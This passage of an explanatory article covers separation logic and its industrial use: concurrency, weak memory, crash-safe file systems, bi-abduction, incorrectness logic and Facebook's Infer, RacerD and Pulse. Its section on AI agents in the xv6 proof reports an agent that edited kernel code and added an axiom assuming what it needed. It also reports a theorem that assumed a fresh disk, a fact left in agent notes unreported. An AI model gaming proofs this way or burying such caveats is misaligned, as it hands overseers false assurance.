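l ↦ 0 * I      (the lock is free, and the invariant owns I)
or  l ↦ 1      (some thread holds the lock and owns I)
```

To acquire the lock, a thread uses an instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, the thread gets nothing from the invariant and tries again. If it was 0, the invariant included I just before the instruction. Afterwards l contains 1, so the invariant is true without I, and the thread can take ownership of I. The rule for acquire, previously assumed, is now proved from the code.

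### Weak memory

Everything so far assumes that a write is visible to all threads at once. Real processors delay and reorder memory accesses to save time. Suppose one core writes the new balance to b and then sets a flag, done, to 1. Another core waits until done is 1 and then reads b. On some processors, the second core can still read the old balance because it did its two reads in the opposite order. To prevent this, the programmer has to insert a fence, an instruction that keeps memory accesses in order.

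To handle such rules, Kaashoek and Zeldovich model memory as a log of all writes. Each core has a position in the log, and a read can return the value of a cell as of that position or any later one. Owning x ↦ v now means that the cell contains v and that the core's position is late enough for it to see the latest write. Passing the cell to another core requires proof that the other core's position is late enough too. Locks provide this, because a core that sees the lock free must also see everything written before the release. Code that always uses locks can therefore keep the simple rules, but code that relies on flags like done needs the complicated ones.

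The memory model is easy to get wrong. The first version of the xv6 proof assumed that writes become visible immediately, but an emulator running on an ordinary x86 machine produced results that this model ruled out. The team weakened the model and redid the proofs. The new model is still stricter than the official RISC-V one, so the theorem doesn't cover every chip that the standard permits. While redoing the proofs for the code that caches disk blocks, one agent made no progress for about two days. Two other agents then reviewed its plans in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the first agent finished the proofs in about two hours. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, earlier program logics for weak memory had handled only small programs.

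### Files and power loss

The frame rule can apply to state other than memory. For example, a specification can treat a file as a resource that a program owns, with the file's bytes as its value. The xv6 specification describes the file system as a map from file numbers to contents. It uses numbers because Unix allows aliases, meaning several names for one file. If the map were organised by name, each write to such a file would have to change several entries.

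Other programs can use the file system at the same time, so the specification of read identifies one instant at which the read takes effect. A proof can then show that a program reading a record from a database file gets the record as it stood at that instant, not a mixture of two concurrent writes. Opening a file takes several steps, because the kernel looks up a path one directory at a time. Other programs can rename or delete things between these steps, so the specification has a separate instant for each one.

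Data on a disk also outlasts the program that wrote it. Suppose the two balances are in different sectors of a disk, and the power fails after the first write of a transfer. The disk then holds 70 and 20, which sum to 90. The lock doesn't help, because the failure ends the thread that was holding it. A lock invariant can be false while a thread holds the lock, but an invariant about the disk must hold no matter when the power fails.

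Crash Hoare Logic adds a crash condition to each specification, describing every state in which a failure could leave the disk. The programmer then proves that the recovery code, which runs at the next start, repairs all of those states. An MIT group introduced the logic in 2015 with FSCQ, a verified file system that runs one operation at a time. The usual way to make the transfer safe is a write-ahead log:

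1. Write the new balances, 70 and 50, to a reserved area of the disk.
2. Write a header that marks them as committed.
3. Copy them to their normal places.
4. Clear the header.

After recovery, the balances sum to 120 no matter when the power fails. If it fails before the header reaches the disk, recovery ignores the log, and the balances are still 100 and 20. If it fails later, recovery copies the new balances again, which does no harm.

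This works only if the disk writes the header completely or not at all. In xv6, a block is two sectors, and the disk guarantees all-or-nothing writes only for single sectors. The proof holds because the 124-byte header fits in the first sector. The proof also has to rule out a disk that reports a write as finished while the data is still in a temporary cache. This follows from the settings xv6's disk driver uses.

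Perennial (2019) extends Iris with crash reasoning, so it covers threads and power loss together. Its developers used it to verify GoJournal, which makes groups of disk writes atomic, and then DaisyNFS, a network file server. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that most earlier work of this kind left the disk driver unverified. Their own proof includes the driver, and exposed a bug in which a partly failed write changed a cached block but never reached the log. Programs could read the new data until the kernel reused the cache space, and then the old data came back.

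### What the AI agents did

The xv6 proof covers 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and it took two researchers and their Claude Code agents 102 days. The agents wrote the proofs, but they were poor at choosing abstractions and at setting up ghost state, invariants and rules about which function owns what. They were effective once a function had a clear specification and the shared state had clear invariants.

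The agents also cut corners. One agent could not prove that the function allocating new files was safe from interference by other threads. In one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and in another it added an axiom that assumed what it needed. An automatic report of all axioms exposed the second attempt. The claim had been unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. When deleting a file, the kernel marked the file's number as free while still using that number.

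For a time, the theorem about power loss assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk, so it showed nothing about data surviving a crash. An agent had recorded this in its notes, among many other details, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was done. They have since proved the theorem for a disk that keeps its contents.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested the narrower task of writing proofs for given statements. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, with up to thirty attempts at each. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library, including its locks. They point out that earlier benchmarks consisted almost entirely of sequential code. However, Iris is a public library, so the model may have seen human proofs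 of these lemmas in training. Experts had also already chosen the definitions and lemmas, which was the hard part for the xv6 agents.

### Databases, remote services and people

A database table can be a resource in the same way as a file, with one cell per row. A transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, then acts as the lock. It receives the rows it uses and must restore the invariant before it commits. Transactions made the proofs for DaisyNFS much simpler. DaisyNFS runs each file operation as a GoJournal transaction, so its developers could reason about the operation as if nothing else were running.

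That argument relies on GoJournal's proof. If the database is unverified, a proof about the transfer code has to assume that the database meets its specification, and that specification has to match the isolation setting in use. Many databases let programmers choose weaker isolation between transactions for speed, and under some of these settings two transfers can both read b before either writes to it, as the two threads did at the start. Everyone who writes to the table also has to preserve the invariant. An administrator who corrects one balance by hand, outside the verified code, can break it.

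Aneris and Grove are among the logics built on Iris for programs that run on several machines. In Aneris, a network address can have a condition that every message sent there must satisfy. Senders must prove that their messages satisfy it, so receivers can assume it, much as threads do with a lock invariant. This works when all the senders have proofs. If the program communicates with a payment company's server, one can still prove that the local code handles every possible reply safely, but not that the payment happened.

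If the bank asks such a server to pay out 30 and gets no answer, either the request or the reply may have been lost. Resending the request risks paying 60, while giving up risks paying nothing. The standard solution is to number the requests and have the server ignore repeats. The bank's proof must then assume that the server does this.

When a program follows no specification, a proof can rely on a barrier instead of an assumption about the program. The xv6 theorem allows ordinary programs to execute any instructions, because the hardware keeps them out of the kernel's memory and the proof shows that the kernel configures the hardware correctly. The guarantees about what appears on the screen are weaker. They hold while the user uses only certain commands, and they stop holding if the user overwrites the command shell, although the kernel stays safe. After the user runs an unverified program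 in xv6's sandbox, the screen may show anything, including a fake prompt, until the next restart.

Code agents often run commands that have no specification. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the file system. The paper proposes a file system that shows the effects of each command and can undo them. This proves nothing before a command runs, but it works even when nobody knows which files the command will affect.

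| Shared state | What one can prove | Main assumptions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private heap | The code meets its specification and leaves the rest of memory unchanged | No other thread has access; the verifier models the language correctly | Dafny, Viper, Verus |
| Lock-protected memory | The invariant is true whenever the lock is free | All code with access follows the rules; deadlock needs a separate argument | VerCors, Iris |
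| Lock-free memory | The invariant is true after every instruction | The memory model allows everything the processor does | Iris, including Kaashoek and Zeldovich's extension for RISC-V |
| Files | Each call has the stated effect; after a power cut, an update is complete or absent | The disk writes single sectors atomically and keeps what it has confirmed; barriers stop other programs | Crash Hoare Logic, Perennial |
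| Database rows | Each transaction preserves the invariant | The database isolates transactions and keeps committed data; everyone who writes to the table preserves the invariant | Perennial for a verified transaction system; otherwise any verifier, with an assumed specification of the database |
| Remote services | With both ends verified, they follow the protocol; otherwise, the local code handles any reply safely | The network model is right; an unverified service behaves as documented | Aneris, Grove |

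## How can a tool check one change without rereading the whole codebase?

Modular verification needs a specification for every function, and most industrial code has none. In 2008, when analysing 10,000 lines of code accurately was a research achievement, the computer scientist Cristiano Calcagno asked what stopped tools like SpaceInvader, an analyser he had worked on, from handling millions. O'Hearn recounts in *Separation Logic* that he answered that a person had to supply the preconditions. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues recall in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2011) that they studied a program for days or weeks before they could start the analysis.

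A tool can infer a specification for each function from the function's own code and the specifications of the functions it calls, using a technique called bi-abduction. The tool stores each inferred specification, called a summary, for later use.

### Inferring what a function needs

Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, means inferring a hypothesis that would explain something. For example, if a function writes to the cell at x, the tool can hypothesise that the cell must exist when the function starts.

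At each call, the tool has a formula A for the memory it knows about and a precondition G for the called function. It looks for a missing part M and a leftover frame F such that A \* M entails G \* F. Suppose A is x ↦ 0 \* z ↦ 5 and G is x ↦ 0 \* y ↦ 1. The cell at x is in both. G also requires a cell at y containing 1, so M is y ↦ 1. The call doesn't need the cell at z, so F is z ↦ 5. Both sides of the entailment now describe the same three cells:

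```
x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 5   *   y ↦ 1     entails     x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 1   *   z ↦ 5
      A               M                         G               F
```

This situation arises in the following function, which prepares a job and then starts it:

```
launch(x, y, z):
    *x = 0
    *z = 5
    begin(x, y)
```

Suppose the tool already has the summary {x ↦ 0 \* y ↦ 1} begin(x, y) {x ↦ 1 \* y ↦ 1}. It begins the analysis of launch with emp, as if the function needed no memory at all, and solves one bi-abduction problem per line:

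| Command | Known before (A) | Required (G) | Missing (M) | Left over (F) | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \*x = 0 | emp | x ↦ − | x ↦ − | emp | x ↦ 0 |
| \*z = 5 | x ↦ 0 | z ↦ − | z ↦ − | x ↦ 0 | x ↦ 0 \* z ↦ 5 |
| begin(x, y) | x ↦ 0 \* z ↦ 5 | x ↦ 0 \* y ↦ 1 | y ↦ 1 | z ↦ 5 | x ↦ 1 \* y ↦ 1 \* z ↦ 5 |

The missing parts together make up the precondition of launch, and the final state is its postcondition:

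{ x ↦ − \* z ↦ − \* y ↦ 1 } launch(x, y, z) { x ↦ 1 \* y ↦ 1 \* z ↦ 5 }

The frame rule lets the tool carry F past each call unchanged. It also lets the tool add y ↦ 1 to the function's starting state when it finds that the last line needs that cell. The earlier lines ran without the cell, so they cannot have changed it, and the tool doesn't have to analyse them again.

Setting M to the whole of G would supply everything `begin` requires, but A \* M would then contain x ↦ 0 twice, which no heap can satisfy. The tool rejects such solutions because a function with an impossible precondition satisfies any postcondition. It also tries to keep M small, because every caller would have to provide any unnecessary cells.

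M must also describe only things that exist when the function starts. Calcagno and colleagues give the example of a function that gets a number from f and passes it to g, which requires a nonzero number. If the summary of f allows any result, no precondition can guarantee that the number is nonzero, so the analysis of the function fails.

For the bank's transfer function, bi-abduction finds that the first read needs a cell at a and the second needs a cell at b. The resulting precondition, a ↦ A \* b ↦ B, matches the one in the hand-written specification. The match is partly luck, because a single cell would be enough if a and b were equal, and the algorithm ignores that case. The inferred postcondition is much weaker than the hand-written one. The formulas that Calcagno and colleagues use can state that two values are equal or different but include no arithmetic, so the summary guarantees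 that both accounts still exist but not how much money they hold. Tools use such summaries to prove that code doesn't misuse pointers or leak memory.

### From small functions to large ones

The tool starts with functions that call no others, using ready-made specifications for basic commands such as reading, writing and allocating memory. It then analyses the functions that call those, and so on up the call graph, without anyone having to annotate the code.

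In the mail server Cyrus, for example, the function freeattvalues frees a linked list, and freeentryatts frees a list whose elements each contain such a list. The summary of freeattvalues covers only the inner list. When the tool reaches freeentryatts's call to freeattvalues, it treats the outer list as the frame.

The tool can analyse a function without its callers, so it can be used on libraries and unfinished programs. If it fails on one function, it can still get results for others. Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype, Abductor, on a version of the Linux kernel with 3 million lines of code and 143,768 functions. With a limit of one second per function, it took 2 hours and 40 minutes on one processor core and found a summary with a satisfiable precondition for 60% of the functions. Most summaries were simple because few functions traverse whole data structures.

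Loops need an extra step. If a loop frees a linked list one node at a time, the tool infers on the first pass that one node must exist, on the second that two must exist, and so on without end. To stop this, it replaces two linked nodes with a list segment of any length. Further passes then add nothing new.

This is a guess that what works for two nodes works for any number. Calcagno and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a program that works on lists of two or three nodes rarely fails on lists of four or five. Some programs do, such as a loop that moves forward two nodes per pass and crashes on lists of odd length. The tool therefore runs a second analysis from each guessed precondition, without abduction, and discards the guess if the proof fails. For the loop that moves two nodes at a time, the only precondition left is that the list is empty.

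### When a diff arrives

The tool stores its summaries on disk. Blackshear, Distefano and Villard (2017), in *Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI*, show this arrangement in Facebook's Infer, where a scheduler and a results database serve a variety of analyses. When a diff arrives, the tool can proceed as follows:

1. Find the functions whose code has changed.
2. Analyse each of them again, using stored summaries for the functions they call.
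3. Compare each new summary with the old one. If they are the same, stop, because the callers' results depended only on the summary.
4. If they differ, analyse the direct callers again and return to step 3 for each of them.

The time a recheck takes depends on how many functions these steps reach. In the Linux experiment, analysis averaged about 0.07 seconds per function. At that rate, reanalysing one changed function and 20 callers would take about 1.4 seconds, even if the rest of the kernel were ten times larger. This excludes the time to fetch and build the code. In an interview with Facebook Research (2019), bi-abduction's developers recall demonstrating this in talks. They would analyse a few hundred thousand lines of code, often OpenSSL, in about 20 minutes, then fix a bug and rerun the tool in seconds.

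Here is a case where step 4 matters. The bank has a function that allocates memory for a new account and stops the program if there is none left, and another function that opens an account with a bonus of 10:

```
open_account():
    p = malloc()
    if p = nil: stop the program
    return p

open_with_bonus():
    p = open_account()
    *p = 10
    return p
```

The command malloc returns either a new cell or nil. Since open_account only returns in the case where it has a cell, its summary is

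{ emp } open_account() { result ↦ − }

In open_with_bonus, the write needs a cell at p, and the summary of open_account provides one. Nothing is missing, so the precondition is emp.

Now a code agent, told to stop the server from shutting down when memory runs short, deletes the line with the check. There is nothing wrong with the new open_account on its own, but its summary has changed:

{ emp } open_account() { result ↦ −, or result = nil and emp }

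The tool therefore analyses open_with_bonus again and considers two cases after the call. If p points to a cell, everything works as before. If p is nil, the write still requires p ↦ −, but no cell can exist at nil, so no M will make the entailment useful. The tool also cannot pass the requirement on to the callers of open_with_bonus, because they cannot control whether malloc succeeds. It therefore reports a possible null-pointer error at \*p = 10, a line the agent did not edit.

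The tool's settings determine whether anyone sees that report during code review. By default, Infer comments during review only on new errors in changed files. *Continuous Reasoning* (O'Hearn, 2018), which argues that formal reasoning should keep pace with a codebase as programmers change it, calls this policy lean reporting. If open_with_bonus is outside the changed files, the warning won't appear until a run reports on the whole codebase.

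According to the abstract of a 2023 talk on Infer at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, the benefits of incremental analysis, which reuses old results, were in the past "more theoretical than practical". This was because it was hard to determine reliably which functions a change affected, to store and deliver summaries efficiently at large scale, and to avoid inconsistent or less precise results. The talk presented recent progress on all three problems.

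A tool can lose precision by keeping outdated results. Suppose someone restores the check in open_account, but the tool adds the new result to the old one without deleting the nil case. It will then keep warning about a bug that no longer exists. Van der Plas and Stiévenart describe an earlier incremental method that was often faster than a full analysis but sometimes less precise, because it could not delete outdated results. They propose three strategies for regaining the precision.

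### When the saving disappears

If half the codebase directly or indirectly calls a logging function, a change to that function's summary could force the tool to reanalyse that half. But when a caller's own summary stays the same, the tool doesn't have to continue to that caller's callers. For instance, a caller of open_account that checks for nil and stops the program if it finds it would keep its old summary, so the tool wouldn't need to reanalyse the functions that call it.

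Recursion also increases the amount of analysis. If three functions call each other in a circle, none of them can come first in the bottom-up order. The tool has to treat them as a group and repeat the analysis until their summaries stop changing. If one function is edited, the tool has to reanalyze the whole group, which is large in some programs.

A function pointer is a variable that holds a function's address, so a program can choose at run time which function to call. The Linux kernel calls device drivers this way. The tool often can't determine from the code of such a call which function's summary to use, or which callers to recheck when a driver changes. Calcagno and colleagues, who call this a longstanding open problem, treated these calls as calls to unknown functions with a footprint separate from the caller's. A more cautious tool could assume the call might reach any function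 of the right type, but then an edit to any of those functions could force it to reanalyse the caller.

If a library's source code is unavailable, the tool can't infer a summary from it. Someone can write one by hand, but it has to be correct and stay correct when the library changes. A diff that upgrades a library may edit only a version number, so the tool has no changed function to start from, even though the upgrade may affect many callers.

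### Where the guarantees weaken

Calcagno and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound. Any summary it finds is a true triple, and the function makes no pointer errors when started in memory that satisfies the precondition. The proof covers an idealised language without threads or function pointers, and real C programs use features outside it.

In the large experiments, the tool assumed that an unknown library function could return any value but had no side effects. If such a function frees the memory it receives, the tool will wrongly accept code that uses that memory afterwards. The tool also ignored threads, so its results for multithreaded programs don't rule out interference between threads.

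A true summary can also be too narrow to be useful. Abductor found summaries with satisfiable preconditions for all 121 functions in a Windows driver for Firewire cable connections. But the precondition for the function that handles device removal excluded many paths through the code, so the summary guaranteed nothing about them. SpaceInvader had earlier proved a corrected version of the same driver free of pointer errors, using hand-written code that described how Windows calls the driver. Calcagno and colleagues therefore did not claim that Abductor had verified the driver as thoroughly as SpaceInvader had.

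Simplifying data structures causes a different kind of failure. Abductor's list formulas record how nodes are linked but not how their values are ordered. In a test on the standard program for merging two sorted lists, the tool generated 30 candidate preconditions and discarded them all. The program can stop partway through one list because of the values in it, and the tool wrongly inferred that this list didn't need a proper end. The second analysis prevented a false guarantee, but the tool had no summary for a correct program.

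The number of cases can also grow too fast. A function with 20 independent if statements has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. An analysis that has to cover all behaviours can't skip any of them, but it can stop after a time limit or merge cases into a less precise one. Suppose p points to a cell and a status variable is 1 in one case, while p is nil and the status is 0 in the other. The merged case may record only that p might be nil and that the status is 0 or 1, without the link between them. The tool will then warn about code that correctly checks the status before using p.

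The same weaknesses limit what a programmer can learn from a failed proof. Abductor reported 84 possible memory leaks in the Cyrus functions it couldn't summarise. On a quick inspection, 19 were clearly real and 26 were false. Calcagno and colleagues could not easily classify the other 39 without knowing the code better.

### Describing only what can happen

Raad, Vanegue and colleagues point out in *A General Approach to Under-approximate Reasoning about Concurrent Programs* that, because Hoare triples cover all behaviours, a failed proof may be a false alarm. False alarms are a problem for a tool that comments on code reviews. O'Hearn's first axiom for such tools is "Don't Spam the Developers!", according to lecture slides from FLOLAC, a summer school on logic and computation.

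O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2020) reverses the requirement on the postcondition. Let post(C, P) be the set of all states in which C can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. Then:

```
{P} C {Q}   means that post(C, P) is contained in Q
[P] C [Q]   means that Q is contained in post(C, P)
```

In the second kind of triple, the program must be able to reach every state that satisfies Q from some state that satisfies P. Suppose a bank charges a fee of 5 when the transfer amount n is over 1,000, and nothing otherwise. If the program can start in any state, the postcondition "fee ≥ 0" is correct in Hoare logic. It is wrong in incorrectness logic because it allows a fee of 3, which the bank never charges. The postcondition "n > 1,000 and fee = 5" leaves out the smaller transfers, which makes it wrong in Hoare logic but is allowed in incorrectness logic.

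Incorrectness logic therefore allows a tool to leave out behaviours. For example, the tool can examine 50 paths out of a million and ignore the rest. If it finds an error on one of the 50, the error is real, provided the tool's model of the language and libraries is right. In the account example, the error reported for open_with_bonus is real if malloc can return nil on the bank's servers.

To analyse functions separately, such a tool also needs a frame rule, and simply combining the two logics doesn't produce a sound one. The trouble comes from freeing memory. In ordinary separation logic, freeing the cell at x turns x ↦ 1 into emp. Adding the frame x ↦ 2 to both sides gives

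[ x ↦ 1 \* x ↦ 2 ] free(x) [ x ↦ 2 ]

No heap satisfies the precondition, so the program can't reach any state from it. The triple is false because its postcondition describes a state that is supposedly reachable. (With Hoare's curly brackets it would be true but useless, since it would apply to no heap.) Incorrectness separation logic, which Raad and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Local Reasoning About the Presence of Bugs*, solves this by recording that x has been deallocated. Freeing the cell turns x ↦ 1 into freed(x) instead of emp. With the same frame, the postcondition becomes freed(x) \* x ↦ 2, which no heap satisfies either, so the triple is true. The record also helps detect code that later uses the freed cell.

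Bi-abduction also works in this logic. It still adds the missing part to the precondition and carries the frame over, but summaries now include ways for a function to fail. *Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a function that stores a number at an address it receives. One part of its summary covers success when the address is valid, and another covers failure when the address is null. Reporting every such function would annoy programmers, so a tool treats the failure as a latent bug and reports it only if some caller can pass null.

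Latent bugs matter when AI-written code joins an existing project. Lin and colleagues had AI assistants rewrite functions from 19 open-source C projects. One rewritten function, in a program that reads Flash files, copied data through a pointer without checking whether it was null. This was only a latent bug on its own, but the existing code set the pointer to null after handling each frame and then called the function again for the next one. Pulse, an analysis engine based on incorrectness separation logic, reported the error in the existing code, at the loop that made the calls. Lin and colleagues built a tool that traces such errors back to their origin and wraps the call in a check for null.

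If this kind of tool reports nothing, the code may still contain bugs on paths the tool skipped. Skipping paths can also make the tool stop too early when it relies on stored summaries. Suppose it reaches its limit on cases and leaves out the case where the edited open_account returns nil. The new summary is then identical to the old one, so the tool stops at step 3 and doesn't recheck open_with_bonus. Stopping when a summary is unchanged is safe only if the analysis covers all behaviours.

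## What have analysers based on separation logic achieved in industry?

Facebook's programmers have been fixing bugs reported by the analyser Infer since 2014. Infer grew out of the research prototypes Smallfoot, SpaceInvader and Abductor. Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded Monoidics in 2009 to build on this research, and Facebook bought the company in 2013.

Facebook (now Meta) first used Infer on its phone apps. Engineers can fix the website by updating the company's servers, but a fixed app only helps people who install the new version. When Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, the tool reported null-pointer errors, memory leaks and resource leaks (such as files that a program opens and never closes). Programmers were fixing about 80% of the bugs it reported, which amounted to hundreds a month.

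### From nightly lists to code review

At first, Infer ran once a night on the whole Facebook app for Android. Its developers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, even though Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The developers then ran the same analysis during code review and posted the issues as comments on diffs. The share of issues that programmers fixed rose to over 70%, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*.

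The programmers gave two reasons. A report about old code made them stop their current work and recall how that code worked, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. Finding the right person for an old bug was also hard, because whoever wrote the code might have left the company.

The comparison had no control group, and the two deployments probably reported different bugs. The nightly list covered an app already in use, so some of its bugs may rarely have caused trouble, while the comments during review were about code that nobody had used yet.

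The developers aimed for Infer to take an average of 15 to 20 minutes per diff in code review, including the time to fetch and build the code. To report only new issues, Infer analyses the code both with and without the diff. It matches the two sets of results by bug type and error message, ignoring line numbers, so moving a function further down a file doesn't bring up old warnings again.

The 61-step bug in OpenSSL is an example of what Infer can find at this speed. The program would crash at the second of these two lines:

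```
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The second line reads a field through the pointer revtm, which is null if X509_gmtime_adj on the first line returns null. Infer had already computed a summary of that function that included null as a possible result, so it could report the error at the second line. Infer's developers reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL, including this one, and the maintainers fixed them all.

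### Counting fixes instead of errors

By 2019, Facebook's programmers had resolved over 100,000 issues that Infer had reported. These included over 30 types of issue, from null pointers that came from several functions away to violations of simple style rules. The published total doesn't separate these types, so it doesn't show how many crashes were prevented.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* makes no claims about Infer's rates of false positives or false negatives. Nobody knows how many bugs a codebase of millions of lines contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a tool misses. Measuring the share of false reports would mean judging every report by hand while thousands of diffs a day changed the code. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *RacerD*, recall cases in which neither the programmer nor the reviewer could tell, even after hours of work, whether a reported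 bug was real.

Facebook therefore counted two things it could observe: how many reports led someone to change the code, and how many bugs came to light in some other way, such as through a crash, after the tool had missed them.

The fix rate can be much lower than the share of reports that are true. Facebook had a simple check for dead stores, which are values that a program saves but never uses. In theory this check gives no false reports, yet programmers fixed only 70% of its reports before landing the diff. Programmers can have many good reasons not to fix a real bug immediately, such as a plan to fix it in the next diff or a cause in another team's code. The fix rate for RacerD, Infer's data race detector, was 50%. If RacerD lost the same 30 percentage points for such reasons, about 20% of its reports were false. Blackshear and colleagues offer this figure as a guess, and a sample of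 the ignored reports gave them the same impression.

Facebook measured Zoncolan, another of its analysers, in the same way. Zoncolan looks for security holes in the company's server code, over 100 million lines written in Hack, a language derived from PHP. It uses taint analysis, which follows data supplied by outsiders to places where it could do harm. In one example, a web form inserts a member's ID into a web address. An attacker who supplies "../../users/delete_user/" as the ID can redirect the form so that submitting it deletes a user's account.

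Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than manual reviews or reports from outsiders did. About 80% of its reports led to action, and Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have found but missed. Facebook tolerated more false alarms from Zoncolan than from Infer because security holes can do more damage and security engineers screened many of the reports.

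Zoncolan summarises each function separately without using separation logic, and it can analyse the whole codebase in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server. This suggests that these tools are fast mainly because they analyse functions one at a time and store the results. Separation logic makes such summaries possible for code that changes data through pointers.

### RacerD and the abandoned proof

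A data race occurs when two threads can access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. In early 2016, Infer's developers began work on a tool to prove Java programs free of data races and expected a first version to take about two years. Later that year, the engineers responsible for the News Feed in Facebook's Android app asked for help. They wanted to move some of the screen layout work to background threads, so hundreds of classes written for a single thread would have to work with several.

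The News Feed engineers couldn't wait for the proof tool, and their codebase was too large for them to annotate which lock protected which data. The tool's developers therefore gave up on proving the absence of data races and built RacerD, which finds likely races quickly and needs no annotations.

RacerD first summarises each method in a class, recording which data it accesses, whether it holds a lock and whether it runs only on the main thread, which handles the screen. Here is Blackshear and colleagues' example, adapted to a bank's app:

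| Method | Main thread only? | Holds a lock? | Access to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| setFromScreen | Yes | Yes | Write |
| showOnScreen | Yes | No | Read |
| readInBackground | No | Yes | Read |
| updateInBackground | No | Yes | Write |

RacerD then compares the methods in pairs. It treats two accesses as safe if both run on the main thread or both hold a lock. The first three methods are safe together. But updateInBackground can race with showOnScreen, because the first relies on the lock and the second on the main thread, so nothing stops them from running at the same time.

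RacerD analyses each method as if it ran alone, an idea its developers took from concurrent separation logic. This avoids examining the orders in which threads can interleave. Two threads of 40 instructions each can interleave in so many ways that a computer checking a billion a second would need 3.4 million years to check them all.

RacerD's designers left out much of what separation logic covers to keep the analysis fast and the false alarms few. RacerD compares accesses by name, so it misses races between two names for the same object. It also records only how many locks a thread holds, not which ones, so it treats two methods that hold different locks as safe even though they can run at the same time.

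RacerD led to over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. Some changed how the code behaved, while others only added annotations documenting assumptions about threads. The News Feed project succeeded, and scrolling performance improved by more than 5%. Benjamin Jaeger, one of the engineers, said the project "would not have been tenable" without Infer.

Blackshear and colleagues knew of only three races that RacerD had missed during the project, all caused by programming errors in RacerD itself. This surprised them, given how much the design leaves out, and they warned that RacerD might have missed other races without anyone noticing. Races are hard to reproduce, so a count of observed misses is weaker evidence than it would be for bugs that crash an app every time.

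Blackshear and colleagues also compared RacerD with Chord, an academic tool designed to find every race except those involving a few language features. On weblech, a small program for downloading websites, Chord gave 30 warnings, of which 6 were real. RacerD gave 9, all real, including Chord's 6. On the largest program, which had about 176,000 lines, Chord took 1 hour and 47 minutes and RacerD took 21.5 seconds. They checked the warnings by hand for only two of the eight programs, so the accuracy results are much less certain than the speed results.

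Infer's developers tried to close some of RacerD's gaps. One added an analysis of objects that become accessible outside the method that created them, and another a simple analysis of aliases. Both additions gave too many false alarms for Facebook to use them. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, then proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races.

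The theorem assumes that programs have no recursion and that every if statement and loop can take either branch, regardless of its condition. Suppose an app updates a balance in the background only when a fixed setting is on, and reads it without a lock only when the setting is off. The two accesses never happen in the same run, but RacerD ignores the condition and reports a race. Facebook's engineers had told the team that most of their code used simple locking that didn't depend on such conditions, which may explain why RacerD gave few false alarms in practice.

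The theorem applies to a variant called RacerDX, not to the version of RacerD that Facebook used. RacerDX gave 10% to 57% fewer reports on the test programs. The theorem also guarantees nothing about code in which the tool finds no races. Blackshear and colleagues said it was an open problem to build a tool that proves the absence of races and is as fast and easy to use as RacerD.

### Pulse and the comparison on OpenSSL

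Infer's original checker had a similar mismatch, because it was used to find bugs but its theory was designed for proving code safe. When it could not prove a function safe, it used rules of thumb to decide whether to report a bug. Its replacement, Pulse, uses incorrectness separation logic, which is better suited to finding bugs.

Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, tested this approach with a research version called Pulse-X. For null pointers, it mostly reports manifest bugs, which, unlike latent ones, can happen no matter how other code calls the function. Le and colleagues ran Infer and Pulse-X on an old version of OpenSSL and checked which of the reported bugs the maintainers had since fixed:

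| | Bugs reported | Fixed since | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |

Pulse-X had the higher fix rate, but Infer found about twice as many of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. Only 8 of the fixed bugs appeared in both tools' reports, so someone who used both tools would have found 50 fixed bugs by reading 98 reports. Le and colleagues conclude that Pulse-X's fix rate is good enough for use in code review, but they don't claim that the tool is better than Infer.

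Le and colleagues also ran Pulse-X on a test release of OpenSSL 3.0.0, where it took 16 minutes and gave 30 reports. They judged 15 to be real bugs, 10 to be probably false and 5 to be uncertain. They submitted fixes for the 15, and the maintainers agreed that all were real bugs. Infer gave 116 reports on the same code, at least 40 of which looked false, but they didn't investigate them further.

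One of the 15 closely resembled the open_account example. The code called app_malloc to allocate memory and then used the result without checking for null. A maintainer first dismissed the report because app_malloc stops the program when memory runs out. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name in different files, and the error trace from Pulse-X led to the one that returned null. The maintainer then accepted the report and changed that function so that it stops the program too.

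All the false positives that Le and colleagues observed on OpenSSL involved functions whose code was unavailable to Pulse-X. Suppressing every report involving such a function would have removed these false positives, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs. Le and colleagues left this choice to the engineers who deploy the tool.

The reporting rule can hide real bugs too. In the old version of OpenSSL, the function chopup_args allocated memory under a certain condition without checking whether the allocation had succeeded. Pulse-X classified the bug as latent because of the condition. The program's main function met this condition when it called chopup_args, but the call came after 20 if statements and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on cases before it got there.

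Meta adopted a slightly looser version of the rule in Pulse. False positives fell enough for the company to turn on null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines. By 2022, these checks had led programmers to fix tens of new bugs during code review, with a fix rate above 80%.

### What Infer checks now

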